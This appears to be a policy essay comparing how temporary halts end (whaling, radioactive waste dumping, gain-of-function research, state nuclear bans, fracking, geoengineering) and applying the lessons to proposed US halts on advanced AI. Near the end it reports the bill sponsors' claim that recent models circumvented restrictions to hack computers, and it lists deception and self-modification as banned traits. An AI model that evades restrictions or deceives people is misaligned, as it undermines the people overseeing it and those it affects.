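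Governments had good reason to demand inspection by observers, even though the committee had tested its procedure against false catch records. The procedure calculated limits from past catches, so it depended on honest records. In the early 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed tens of thousands more whales than they had reported over several decades, including protected species. The sanctuary is harder to explain as a response to uncertainty, because members voted to close an ocean to whaling regardless of whale numbers, while the 1982 review was meant to assess whether those numbers could support hunting.

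The talks on inspection continued for years. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) shows that members kept the zero limits at the 1998 meeting in Oman and moved the season dates in the tables forward a year. The International Whaling Commission (2000) recorded that members had yet to send written comments on Japan's draft inspection rules. The commission abandoned the negotiations in 2006.

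That year the supporters of whaling briefly had a majority. Meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, members voted 33 to 32 to declare the halt no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the halt would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast.

In 2010, after a group of governments had worked for seven or eight months without reaching full consensus, the commission's chair and vice-chair wrote a compromise text themselves (International Whaling Commission, 2010). It would have kept the halt in place for ten years but allowed countries already hunting whales to take limited numbers under the commission's supervision. Members could not agree on that text either.

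In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by majority vote. The declaration described the commission's purpose as the conservation of whales and supported keeping the halt. It was not binding, but it was a clear sign that the temporary halt was becoming permanent. Japan announced in December that it would leave the commission, and it resumed commercial hunting in its own waters in July 2019. Paragraph 10(e) remains in the commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019).

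Japan says it uses the commission's procedure to calculate its own quotas, and Norway uses a version adjusted to permit larger catches. Only countries that the halt does not bind have used the procedure that the review produced.

### Radioactive waste at sea

The London Convention of 1972, a treaty on dumping at sea, banned the disposal of highly radioactive waste but let governments permit the dumping of less radioactive waste. Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland regularly sank drums of this waste in the north-east Atlantic. In February 1983, after the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru called for a complete ban, the parties passed a resolution to suspend all dumping of radioactive waste until a group of experts delivered its final report. The resolution was not legally binding. Britain opposed it and planned to continue, but British transport unions refused to handle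 the waste.

The experts reported in 1985, which met the condition for ending the suspension, but the parties extended it. *Resolution LDC.21(9)*, issued through the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty, gives their reasons. The experts had found gaps in the science that prevented a rigorous assessment, and had advised that social considerations might in the end outweigh scientific and technical ones. Nobody had compared dumping at sea with disposal on land.

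The new suspension would last until further studies were complete, which had no deadline. One study would cover political, legal, economic and social questions, and another would cover the costs and risks of disposal on land. The parties also asked for studies of whether anyone could prove that "any dumping" of radioactive waste would not harm human life or cause significant damage to the sea.

Experts can estimate the dose that a sunken drum will give to people who eat fish and show that it is tiny, but they cannot prove that no dumping of any kind will ever hurt anyone, so a standard that requires such proof is nearly impossible to meet. The parties had not promised to resume dumping if the studies' findings were favourable. They wanted the studies as a basis for judging proposals to amend the treaty.

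A new intergovernmental panel delivered its final report in 1993, setting out options. By then, political support for a ban had grown. In 1992 the UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro had urged governments to speed up the studies and replace the voluntary suspension with a ban. In October 1993 a Russian navy ship discharged liquid radioactive waste into the Sea of Japan. Japan, which had once planned to dump waste in the Pacific, protested and then backed a ban.

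The parties adopted the ban on dumping nuclear waste at sea on 12 November 1993. Thirty-seven countries voted in favour and none against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*, and each member had 100 days to opt out. Britain, France, Belgium, China and Russia abstained. The Independent reported that Britain had sought the right to opt out after 15 years, citing its own studies on some low-level and intermediate-level wastes. Russia offered to comply from 1995, because its navy still had to dispose of Soviet-era waste, but the conference rejected the offer.

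Britain's request would have worked as an expiry date for any country that chose to use it. The parties instead adopted IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993), which requires them to complete a scientific study of all radioactive waste except high-level waste within 25 years of the ban's entry into force, and every 25 years after that. After each study, they must review whether such waste belongs on the prohibited list. The ban stands unless a two-thirds majority changes the list.

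The 1993 resolution also kept the voluntary suspension in place for any country for which the ban was not yet in force, so a government that opted out could not claim that the old commitment had lapsed. Only Russia stayed outside the ban for long. France and Belgium soon indicated that they would accept it, and Down To Earth reported that Britain and China had followed, while Russia insisted on dumping until 1996. Russia accepted the ban in 2005, and Nuclear Engineering International noted that this brought in all 81 parties.

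The ban took effect on 20 February 1994, so the first study was due by February 2019. The parties finished it more than two years early. They reviewed existing studies by others instead of commissioning new research, according to IMO's account of their 2015 meeting. By then, no government had shown interest in reopening the question, and none had reported deliberate dumping since 1993.

In September 2016, IMO's *Governments reaffirm commitment to protect marine environment* (2016) announced that the parties regarded the study requirement as fulfilled and would keep the ban. The announcement reports this decision by governments but gives no scientific conclusion about how much harm dumping would do. The next study is due by 2044.

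The review was largely a formality as a test of the ban. No government wanted to resume dumping, so a more thorough study was unlikely to change any government's position. The parties therefore put little effort into the review, and keeping the obligation to repeat it in 2044 takes almost no effort.

Science had more influence on which materials the ban covered. Sand dredged from a harbour contains traces of natural radioactivity, so a literal ban on radioactive matter would cover it. The parties therefore exempted material below a threshold that the International Atomic Energy Agency would define. In 1985 they had asked the agency to set such levels, and in 2015 they were still completing guidance on them, including how to assess effects on plants and animals. Throughout this period, officials needed an answer on dredged sand to issue permits.

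### The American funding pause

On 17 October 2014, in response to recent safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain research on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two diseases caused by coronaviruses. U.S. Government (2014) used the term gain-of-function research for work that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. The pause covered projects reasonably expected to make these viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Officials also asked scientists who already had funding, from the government or elsewhere, to stop voluntarily. Biologists had called for a similar voluntary pause in their own field in 1974, over recombinant DNA.

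The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to Congressional Research Service (2025). From the first day, the head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, whereas under the whaling halt, members had to use the research exemption or lodge an objection.

The government planned its review in more detail than either treaty body had. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, would weigh the risks and benefits, compare the research with safer alternatives, and propose ways to judge individual experiments. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, would hold a conference on the board's draft. The board would then send recommendations to the health secretary and other officials, who would write a policy. Once the government adopted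 the policy, it would "declare the end of the research funding pause".

That last step is unusual because the end of the pause depended on the adoption of a policy, whatever the board found about risk. Officials could have ended the pause by adopting a strict policy even if the board had concluded that the research was extremely dangerous. If the board had never reported, the pause would have continued.

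Officials expected the advice to take six months and the policy three, and they aimed to finish within a year. The process took 38 months. The board approved its final report in May 2016, after 19 months. Part of that time went into a risk assessment of about a thousand pages that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. The firm's analysts could compare the risks of different kinds of work more confidently than they could estimate the chance of an accident, because laboratories had kept poor records of human error.

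The board concluded that only a small part of the research posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that existing rules did not cover that part adequately. It recommended that officials review such projects individually before funding them. The White House issued guidance along those lines in January 2017. Each department could then lift its own pause by adopting a review process that met the guidance, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies*, a page by ASPR, the health department's emergency-preparedness office.

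The health department, which oversees NIH, published its framework that December, and NIH lifted its pause the same day. From then on, proposals covered by the framework went to a department-level group as well as the usual scientific reviewers. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four projects that the group has reviewed, two of which had been subject to the 2014 pause.

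Congressional Research Service (2022) found that the health department appeared to be the only agency with a review process under the guidance, and the only one that had reported funding such research. For the rest of the government, the 2014 pause had apparently never met its condition for ending. Agencies with no such research to fund had no reason to set up a review process, so part of the temporary pause remained in force for years without anyone having to justify it.

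Critics objected that the framework covered too little and that the department disclosed too little about its decisions. After another review by the advisory board, the White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also directed agencies to suspend federal funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until the new policy was complete, and to end funding for such work in certain foreign countries.

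Like the 2014 pause, the 2025 suspension lasts until the government writes a policy. The deadline at the start of September 2025 passed without a published policy. The order required the new policy to provide for review and revision at least every four years, but it did not ask an advisory board to weigh the evidence before the policy was written, as officials had done in 2014. Missing the deadline did not restart the funding, because in both years the date applied to the officials writing the policy and the pause continued by default.

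### Who could act on the findings

The whaling scientists could only advise, and a little over a quarter of the voting members could block any change they recommended. The limits stayed the same despite a favourable finding on minke whales and a method for limiting the hunt that was arguably the most thoroughly tested in fisheries management. The outcome was political, because many governments had come to oppose whaling on grounds that no survey could change.

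If paragraph 10(e) had let limits calculated by an agreed procedure take effect unless three-quarters of voters chose to keep the zero limit, 17 of the 65 votes in 2006 would have been enough to reopen whaling. The whaling side had 33, so the review would have decided the outcome. But the paragraph passed in 1982 with only one vote to spare, and this version probably would have failed, since some supporters wanted whaling to end for good. The vague promise of an assessment let people with different hopes vote for the same text, as did the four-year moratorium that ten members of the President's Council on Bioethics could agree on.

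The evidence on dumping radioactive waste at sea was less clear. Experts had neither shown that past dumping caused serious harm nor ruled it out, and the parties chose a ban partly because land disposal was available and coastal populations disliked dumping. A few nuclear states saw a case for dumping some kinds of waste, but all except Russia accepted the ban within months, and Russia accepted it in 2005. Whaling mattered more to the countries that practised it, and Norway and Japan found ways to continue despite the halt.

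The finding had the most influence in the American case, because the people who received it could act on it without winning a vote. The board advised case-by-case review, and the executive branch adopted it. It helped that NIH, which would have to run the new process, had a reason to finish because it wanted to fund the research. Executive control made it easier to end the halt after the review, but also easier to impose a new one without a review, as a president did by order in 2025.

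A review whose findings had automatic legal force would still be political, because governments would fight over who sat on the panel. Many members of the whaling commission's Scientific Committee are government nominees, and they have disagreed for years about how to count minke whales. The committee partly solved this problem when it developed the catch procedure. It agreed on how to judge the competing formulas, ran them all through the same simulated trials, and chose one before anyone had calculated a real quota with it. Governments could likewise fix a standard of safety before the evidence arrives, while they do not yet know whose side it will favour. They would also have to commit then to acting on the result, which the whaling commission never did.

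## Halts that end only when a condition is met

Unlike the whaling commission, California's legislators committed in advance to a condition for ending their halt. In 1976 they banned new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the country had an approved way to dispose of its most radioactive waste. Fifty years later the country still has no approved way to do so, and the ban remains in force.

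A halt that ends only when a condition is met has no end date, so it cannot lapse during an oil-price spike or because a vote came too late. Its drafters also do not have to guess when the evidence will arrive, but they have to accept that the halt may never end.

How such a halt works depends largely on who certifies that its condition has been met. If the drafters name nobody, each government or company can decide for itself. If they name an official, the wording of the condition also matters, because a condition that anyone can check leaves less room for delay than one that rests on the official's judgment.

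It also matters whether those subject to the halt can meet its condition. A company whose product is halted can pay for trials, but it cannot make another government pass a law. If the halt depends on such a law, the company will do better to spend its money lobbying to have the halt repealed. Drafters of bills and treaties to halt advanced AI face the same choices.

### California's waste condition

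California's 1976 law halts all new nuclear fission plants until a condition on waste disposal is met. According to the text on LegalFix, a website of statutes, the California Energy Commission must find that a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must then report to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding by majority vote. Disposal must be permanent, but a site need not be open when the commission decides.

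A companion section in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code* tells the commission to keep accepting and processing applications for new plants while it withholds the certificates, so a developer could have its paperwork ready on the day the condition was met. Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), which argues for repeal, notes that the law exempted the plants at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. Diablo Canyon still produces the kind of waste that justifies the ban on new plants. A ballot initiative proposed in 2015 would have applied the condition there too, but it never reached the voters.

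Two utilities sued. Under the federal Atomic Energy Act, only the national regulator may judge a reactor's radiation safety, so a state that stopped reactors on that ground would have lost. California argued that its concern was financial. Without somewhere to send spent fuel, each plant's storage pools would fill up, the plant might have to close, and customers would pay for it.

In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted that California had halted new reactors because of their uncertain costs. The justices ruled unanimously that federal law did not override the halt, which surprised many observers, according to the editors' summary of Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983). They declined to search for the legislators' real motives, partly because members vote for the same bill for different reasons. Because the halt's legal basis is uncertain costs,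 proof that reactors were perfectly safe would not end it.

The condition is unmet because the federal government has neither built nor licensed a disposal site. Congress promised in 1982 that the government would start taking spent fuel from power companies in 1998. In 1987 it told officials to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a plan the state fought for decades. The US Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010 and Congress stopped paying for the work. The regulator's staff still finished their evaluation by early 2015, concluding that the design met the technical safety requirements but that the department lacked the necessary rights to land and water.

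The utilities could do little about this, because federal law makes disposal the government's job. Electricity customers had already paid billions of dollars into a fund for it. A working repository abroad would not be enough by itself, because the finding requires American approval.

The California Energy Commission decided in 1978 that the condition had not been met, and confirmed this in 2005. It may interpret the condition more strictly than the legislature wrote it. Its *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes a halt that lasts until the federal government "implements a solution", but the statute requires only a demonstrated and approved disposal method. If the federal government licensed a waste repository, the stricter reading could extend the halt by the years it takes to build one.

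### States that stopped waiting

Many other states passed similar laws. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, counts fourteen states with restrictions, including California, and reports almost half have removed them in the past decade. Energy Central's *States are lifting bans on nuclear power* gives sixteen. The totals probably differ because some states require only an extra approval.

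In 2009 the nuclear industry tried to get bans repealed in six states and failed in all six, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*. The US Department of Energy lists four complete repeals since then, starting with Wisconsin in 2016, and Illinois lifted the last part of its ban in January 2026. Meanwhile, the prospects for a nuclear waste repository got worse.

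Energy Central's summary attributes the latest repeals to electricity demand from data centres, high oil and gas prices during the Iran war, and competition with China and Russia. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also cites climate goals and the hope of new jobs.

| State | What a new plant needs, or needed | What legislators have done |
|---|---|---|
| California | A demonstrated, federally approved means of disposal | Kept the condition; a repeal bill was before them in early 2026 |
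| Oregon | A federal repository and a statewide vote | Kept both conditions |
| Minnesota | Nothing would be enough, since the law bans new reactors outright; the stated reason is the lack of a disposal site | Kept the ban; considered changing it in 2026 |
| Massachusetts | Several conditions, including a statewide vote | Kept them; considered repeal in 2026 |
| Rhode Island, Vermont | Approval by the legislature | Kept the requirement |
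| New Jersey | A disposal method approved by the federal regulator | Replaced the condition in April 2026 |
| Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia | Various conditions | Repealed them in 2016, 2017, 2021 and 2022 |

The table draws mainly on the Department of Energy and on Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, an industry guide.

New Jersey replaced a condition that depended on the federal government with one that developers can meet themselves. Its coastal planning law had required a federally approved method of waste disposal, a requirement that was outdated and could not be met, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). Under the new law, a state commissioner can approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and complies with federal rules. Developers now need only a method for interim storage or disposal on site, according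 to Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*. Because one developer's storage plan frees only that developer, New Jersey has in effect turned its halt into a licensing regime.

*Three US states pave way for new nuclear* (World Nuclear News) lists eight states that still have long-standing halts on new nuclear plants. California's may have little effect. Ralph Cavanagh, a former director at the environmental group NRDC, told Insurance Journal (*California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban*, 2026) that no power company in the state had shown any interest in building such an expensive plant. If he is right, few people lose anything by the halt, which would help explain why it has lasted.

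### New York's hold on fracturing

High-volume hydraulic fracturing frees natural gas by pumping millions of gallons of water, sand and chemicals into a well at a pressure that cracks the rock. Drillers wanted to use it in the Marcellus Shale, which lies under southern New York and much of Pennsylvania. In July 2008 Governor David Paterson told New York's environmental regulator to update its 1992 study of drilling before issuing permits for such wells.

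The condition for ending the hold was therefore a finished review. This condition was more exact than California's and entirely within the state's control, but it determined only when officials would decide and provided no guidance on what they should decide.

Late in 2010 the legislature passed a bill to suspend new drilling permits until 15 May 2011. Paterson vetoed it, objecting that it would also stop conventional wells. He instead ordered that the hold on high-volume fracturing continue, with no fixed end date, until the regulator had completed a revised review.

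In 2012 the regulator asked the state health department to examine the health risks, which added two more years to the review. Landowners and the bankruptcy trustee of a gas company, who were affected by the hold but could not complete the review themselves, sued to make the state finish it. A judge dismissed the cases in July 2014.

New York's health department published its review of high-volume fracking in December 2014, six weeks after Governor Andrew Cuomo won re-election. The department found signs of harm to air, water and newborn babies, but too little evidence to determine how large the risks were or whether rules could control them. It advised against allowing fracking until there was enough scientific evidence to answer those questions. The state's environmental regulator formally prohibited it in June 2015.

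The original condition had been met, and the result was a ban. The health department's advice included a new condition for ending the halt, since it applied only until the science was good enough. Legislators left that condition out when they wrote the ban into statute in 2020, so the ban was no longer tied to later evidence.

Evidence kept arriving because Pennsylvania had allowed thousands of wells in the same rock. In 2023 University of Pittsburgh researchers working for that state reported more severe asthma attacks among people living near producing wells, and more lymphoma, though not more leukaemia, among children who lived close by. They compared people near wells with people farther away, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The findings still give New York's caution more support than it had in 2014. The condition written in 2008 was about completing a review, so later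 findings for or against drilling could not affect whether it was met.

### Geoengineering

The vaguest condition of the three comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty to protect living species. Its parties met in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010 and adopted guidance on geoengineering, which means large-scale intervention to counter climate change. Proposed methods include reflecting sunlight back into space and fertilising the ocean so that algae absorb carbon.

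Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, governments should ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and they have appropriately considered the environmental, social and economic risks. The guidance applies in the absence of effective global regulation. It exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and have assessed the possible effects beforehand.

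The paragraph opens by inviting governments to consider the guidance "according to national circumstances and priorities", so a government that ignores it breaks no treaty obligation. The United States is not a party to the convention. *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering*, in the chemistry magazine C&EN, overstated this by reporting that more than 190 nations had agreed to a ban.

The parties did not say what would count as an adequate scientific basis or appoint anyone to decide whether one existed. In 2012 they noted that no single approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and invited governments to report what they had done to apply the guidance. The treaty's secretariat asked for reports in 2013 and 2015. Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia replied.

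The guidance has still had some influence. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons from Mexico carrying sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the 2010 decision. Nobody could have taken the company to court under the decision, but it gave officials an existing position to adopt.

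The parties have reaffirmed the halt several times. In 2016, they acknowledged that existing international law was "an incomplete basis for global regulation" (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Climate-related geoengineering*). At their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, they urged governments to ensure that the halt was implemented, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering. *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024) also reports that the meeting reaffirmed the earlier decisions. Urging governments to act is firmer than inviting them to consider something, but it still does not bind them.

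Scientists and lawyers now disagree about whether anyone could ever meet the condition. In an article described in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), an international group led by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh argues that only full-scale deployment could show how reflecting sunlight would affect the climate, so any programme able to supply the evidence would itself impose the risks. The group opposes all outdoor experiments, a stricter position than the 2010 guidance. A UN Environment Programme working paper from May 2026 found that the technique was not currently a viable response to climate change, but treated continued research under global oversight as prudent.

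Small tests cannot reveal how rainfall would shift across a continent, as the group says, but they could rule out some methods, for example by showing that particles clump together and fall too quickly. Research allowed under the exemption may therefore provide good reasons to keep the halt more easily than reasons to end it. Bart Gordon, the outgoing chairman of the House science committee, warned in 2010 that stopping research would leave governments ignorant of their options, though he did not favour deploying the technology.

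### Hardened halt or remaining danger

If the condition for ending a halt remains unmet, the danger that prompted the halt may still exist, or the halt may have become entrenched after the danger passed. The wording of the condition is the same in both cases, so someone has to check whether the original reason for the halt still holds.

California's nuclear waste still has no permanent disposal site, but the harm that the state described to the Supreme Court has mostly not occurred. Plant owners kept their reactors running by moving older fuel from pools into steel and concrete casks, and the federal government has paid them more than ten billion dollars in compensation for missing its 1998 deadline. Judged by the reason California gave in court, the halt seems to have outlasted its justification. But a Californian who objects to making more waste before there is a place to bury it has as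 much reason to support the halt as in 1976, and some of the legislators who voted for it may have held that view.

The geoengineering guidance could easily become permanent because its standard is vague and it names no one to certify that the standard has been met. Yet the lawyers who want a permanent commitment against the technology consider it unfit for use now, and the UN paper that favours more research reaches the same conclusion. That agreement is better evidence that the danger remains than the wording of the 2010 decision.

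Repeals are also ambiguous. Legislators in Wisconsin and Kentucky may have voted for repeal because they thought storing nuclear waste in casks was safe enough, or because they thought more electricity was worth the remaining risk.

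## How halts on AI development would end

Proposals to halt work on advanced AI rarely include an end date. Most would last until some condition is met, and several leave open who decides whether it has been. The main exceptions are a 2023 open letter, whose signatories asked for a halt of at least six months, and a philosopher's call for a halt until 2050. No legislature has enacted any of these proposals. The only halts so far are pauses that AI companies imposed on their own work in 2026.

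### Open letters and papers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for "at least 6 months". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but they did not suggest how long it should last.

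"Pause Giant AI Experiments," an open letter published in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Six months was a minimum, so a laboratory that restarted in the fifth month would have broken the pause, but the letter gave no date when laboratories would be free to restart. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols with outside experts. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Read as a condition for restarting, that sentence would have extended the pause until people had that confidence, even if laboratories had planned to restart in the autumn, when the six months ended. No major laboratory stopped, so this conflict never arose in practice.

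In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious AI or knowingly risks doing so, because conscious machines might suffer. Research in the meantime would refine the moratorium, and he allowed that it might lead to repeal before 2050 or to a strict ban afterwards. Written as law, his proposal would need a body to choose between those outcomes and a default in case it could not agree. Taken literally, "until 2050" means the moratorium would expire that year unless it was extended.

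A date that far off would do little to win over opponents. By Gersen's arithmetic, at the same 10 per cent discount rate, the people restrained would lose about 95 per cent as much from a 29-year halt as from a permanent one.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, sets a condition for ending a halt instead of a date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

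In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement to justify a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). His terms for ending a halt were quite different from theirs.

### Data centres: until Congress passes other laws

Sanders's bill, S. 4214, would halt work on AI data centres across the United States with no end date, whereas most local data-centre halts last a year or less. From the day of enactment, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre, and work already under way would have to stop. The halt would cover any site that developers use to build or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with equipment typical of AI work, such as liquid cooling.

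The halt would last until Congress had enacted one or more laws that "ensure" a list of aims, and until one of those laws expressly ended it. The aims fall into three groups:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses from AI.
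- Future data centres must not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and nearby communities must be able to reject them.

This is a termination condition, and it requires Congress to end the halt expressly. Without that requirement, if Congress passed separate laws on product approval, workers and electricity prices that did not mention the halt, a developer could start construction and argue in court that the condition had been met. A judge would then have to decide whether the three laws really ensured that AI did not threaten the future of humanity. The requirement leaves that decision to Congress, which would make it by including or leaving out one sentence. California's waste condition depends on a commission's finding, whereas here the legislature that imposes the halt also certifies its end.

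The aims listed in S. 4214 have limited legal force. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the halt whether or not the aims had been met. Legally, the bill is close to a permanent ban with a list of aims attached. Ending the halt would take the approval of both houses and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

The list of aims could still matter politically, since anyone proposing a repeal would have to explain which aims no longer counted. Data-centre builders and chip makers would also have a reason to support AI regulation, because it would let them resume work. It is doubtful that they would push for it, though, since repealing the halt outright takes one law, while meeting its condition may take several. The nuclear industry, in a similar position, tried to overturn the state bans themselves.

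Combining so many aims probably makes the halt harder to end. Even if Congress solved the safety problem to everyone's satisfaction, it would not meet the condition for ending the halt without also legislating on union labour. A law can achieve some of the aims directly, such as banning subsidies, but others are outcomes that no law can guarantee. Legislators can order a utility to protect its customers, but they cannot be sure that a large new customer will never push up bills. Members who disliked data centres could therefore always argue that the proposed laws did not "ensure" enough.

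S. 4214 also includes a kind of scheduled review. The energy secretary would have to report to Congress every quarter on each data centre's finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. These reports would be relevant to the bill's aims for data centres, but nobody would have to report on its other aims, which concern the safety of AI products and AI's effect on employment elsewhere. Congress would not have to respond to the reports. Companies could go on training models in the data centres they already had, and evidence about AI would keep accumulating, but the end of the halt would not depend on that evidence.

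A separate part of the bill would halt exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. This export halt has its own condition, which each country would have to meet separately. Probably no country, including the United States, would have such laws on the day of enactment. If Congress later ended the construction halt without addressing exports, the export halt would stay in force. Molloy and colleagues' advice to settle exactly what expires applies here, although nothing in the bill expires in the ordinary sense.

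Because S. 4214 restricts land use, it would also face the question the Supreme Court considered in the Lake Tahoe case. The builder of a half-finished data centre could argue that a halt which ends only when Congress passes several contested laws is not really temporary. The government could answer that the owner may still use the site for something else. That answer is fairly strong against a claim of total loss, but an end date would have made the government's case easier.

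### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a proposal for a broader halt. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The act would combine a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, so whether the halt on a system was permanent or temporary would depend on which provision covered it.

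The ban has no sunset clause. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that once Congress had defined and prohibited superintelligence, only Congress could reverse the prohibition. Some supporters of the bill seem to have a shorter ban in mind. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

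Sanders and Casar changed which systems the permanent ban would cover before they introduced the bill. Their one-page summary from the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, according to a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A system that only equalled human performance would therefore have moved from the permanent ban to a halt that could end. Regulators would still have to decide when a model had improved in enough fields to count as superintelligence, a difficulty raised in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and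 'national emergency'*.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Read strictly, the rule against modification would stop a company from retraining a public model to remove a dangerous ability, unless the act makes an exception. The sponsors want a regulator to supervise such retraining, but the regulator would not exist when the pause began.

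#### When the pause would end

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' one-page summary requires only that the regulator be "up and running" with rules and a process for reviewing models. The stricter condition could lengthen the pause by years. A department can be up and running with an acting head and a few hundred employees, but large agencies almost always have vacancies. If "fully staffed" has its ordinary meaning, a few unfilled posts would keep the pause in force. The summary names no official to declare the department ready, so a developer who thought it was ready might have to ask a court to decide.

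Whatever its exact wording, the condition for ending this pause concerns the government's preparations, not proof that advanced AI is safe. Officials can write rules and hire inspectors without waiting for a scientific discovery, so the pause is similar to a town's freeze on building during rezoning. It also resembles the American funding pause on dangerous virus research, which ran more than two years past its target even though existing agencies did the work.

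Building a new regulator takes time even when its supporters hold office. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. An AI department would need a secretary, money, and technical staff whom the companies it regulates would also want to hire. It would then have to write rules for a field with few precedents. A pause of two or three years seems a reasonable guess, and a political fight could prolong it.

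Both sides would have reasons to act against their usual positions. The Standard notes that the Trump administration has rejected mandatory licensing of new models before release. To end the pause without a repeal, an administration with that view would have to build the licensing department it opposes. AI companies would have an equally strong reason to want the department funded and staffed quickly. A Senate majority that supported the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary, even though it had voted to create the department.

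#### What would follow the pause

Licensing would replace the Sanders–Casar pause when it ended. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. Case-by-case approval also replaced New Zealand's halt on modified organisms, but on a fixed date, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would continue until its replacement was ready.

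Even after the pause ended, each developer would still have to convince the department that its own system was safe. The bill would also ban outright any system with what its sponsors call precursor characteristics. Roll Call's examples include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors maintain that recent models have already circumvented restrictions to hack into computers, created new viruses and automated AI research. If regulators read the ban broadly, the most capable models at the end of the pause might well have at least one forbidden trait, and the halt would become permanent for their developers.

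The secretary would adjust the computing threshold every year, and could cover more developers by lowering it. Depending on the limits on that power, raising the threshold might be another way to end the pause in practice. A hundredfold increase would exempt most developers while the pause formally continued.

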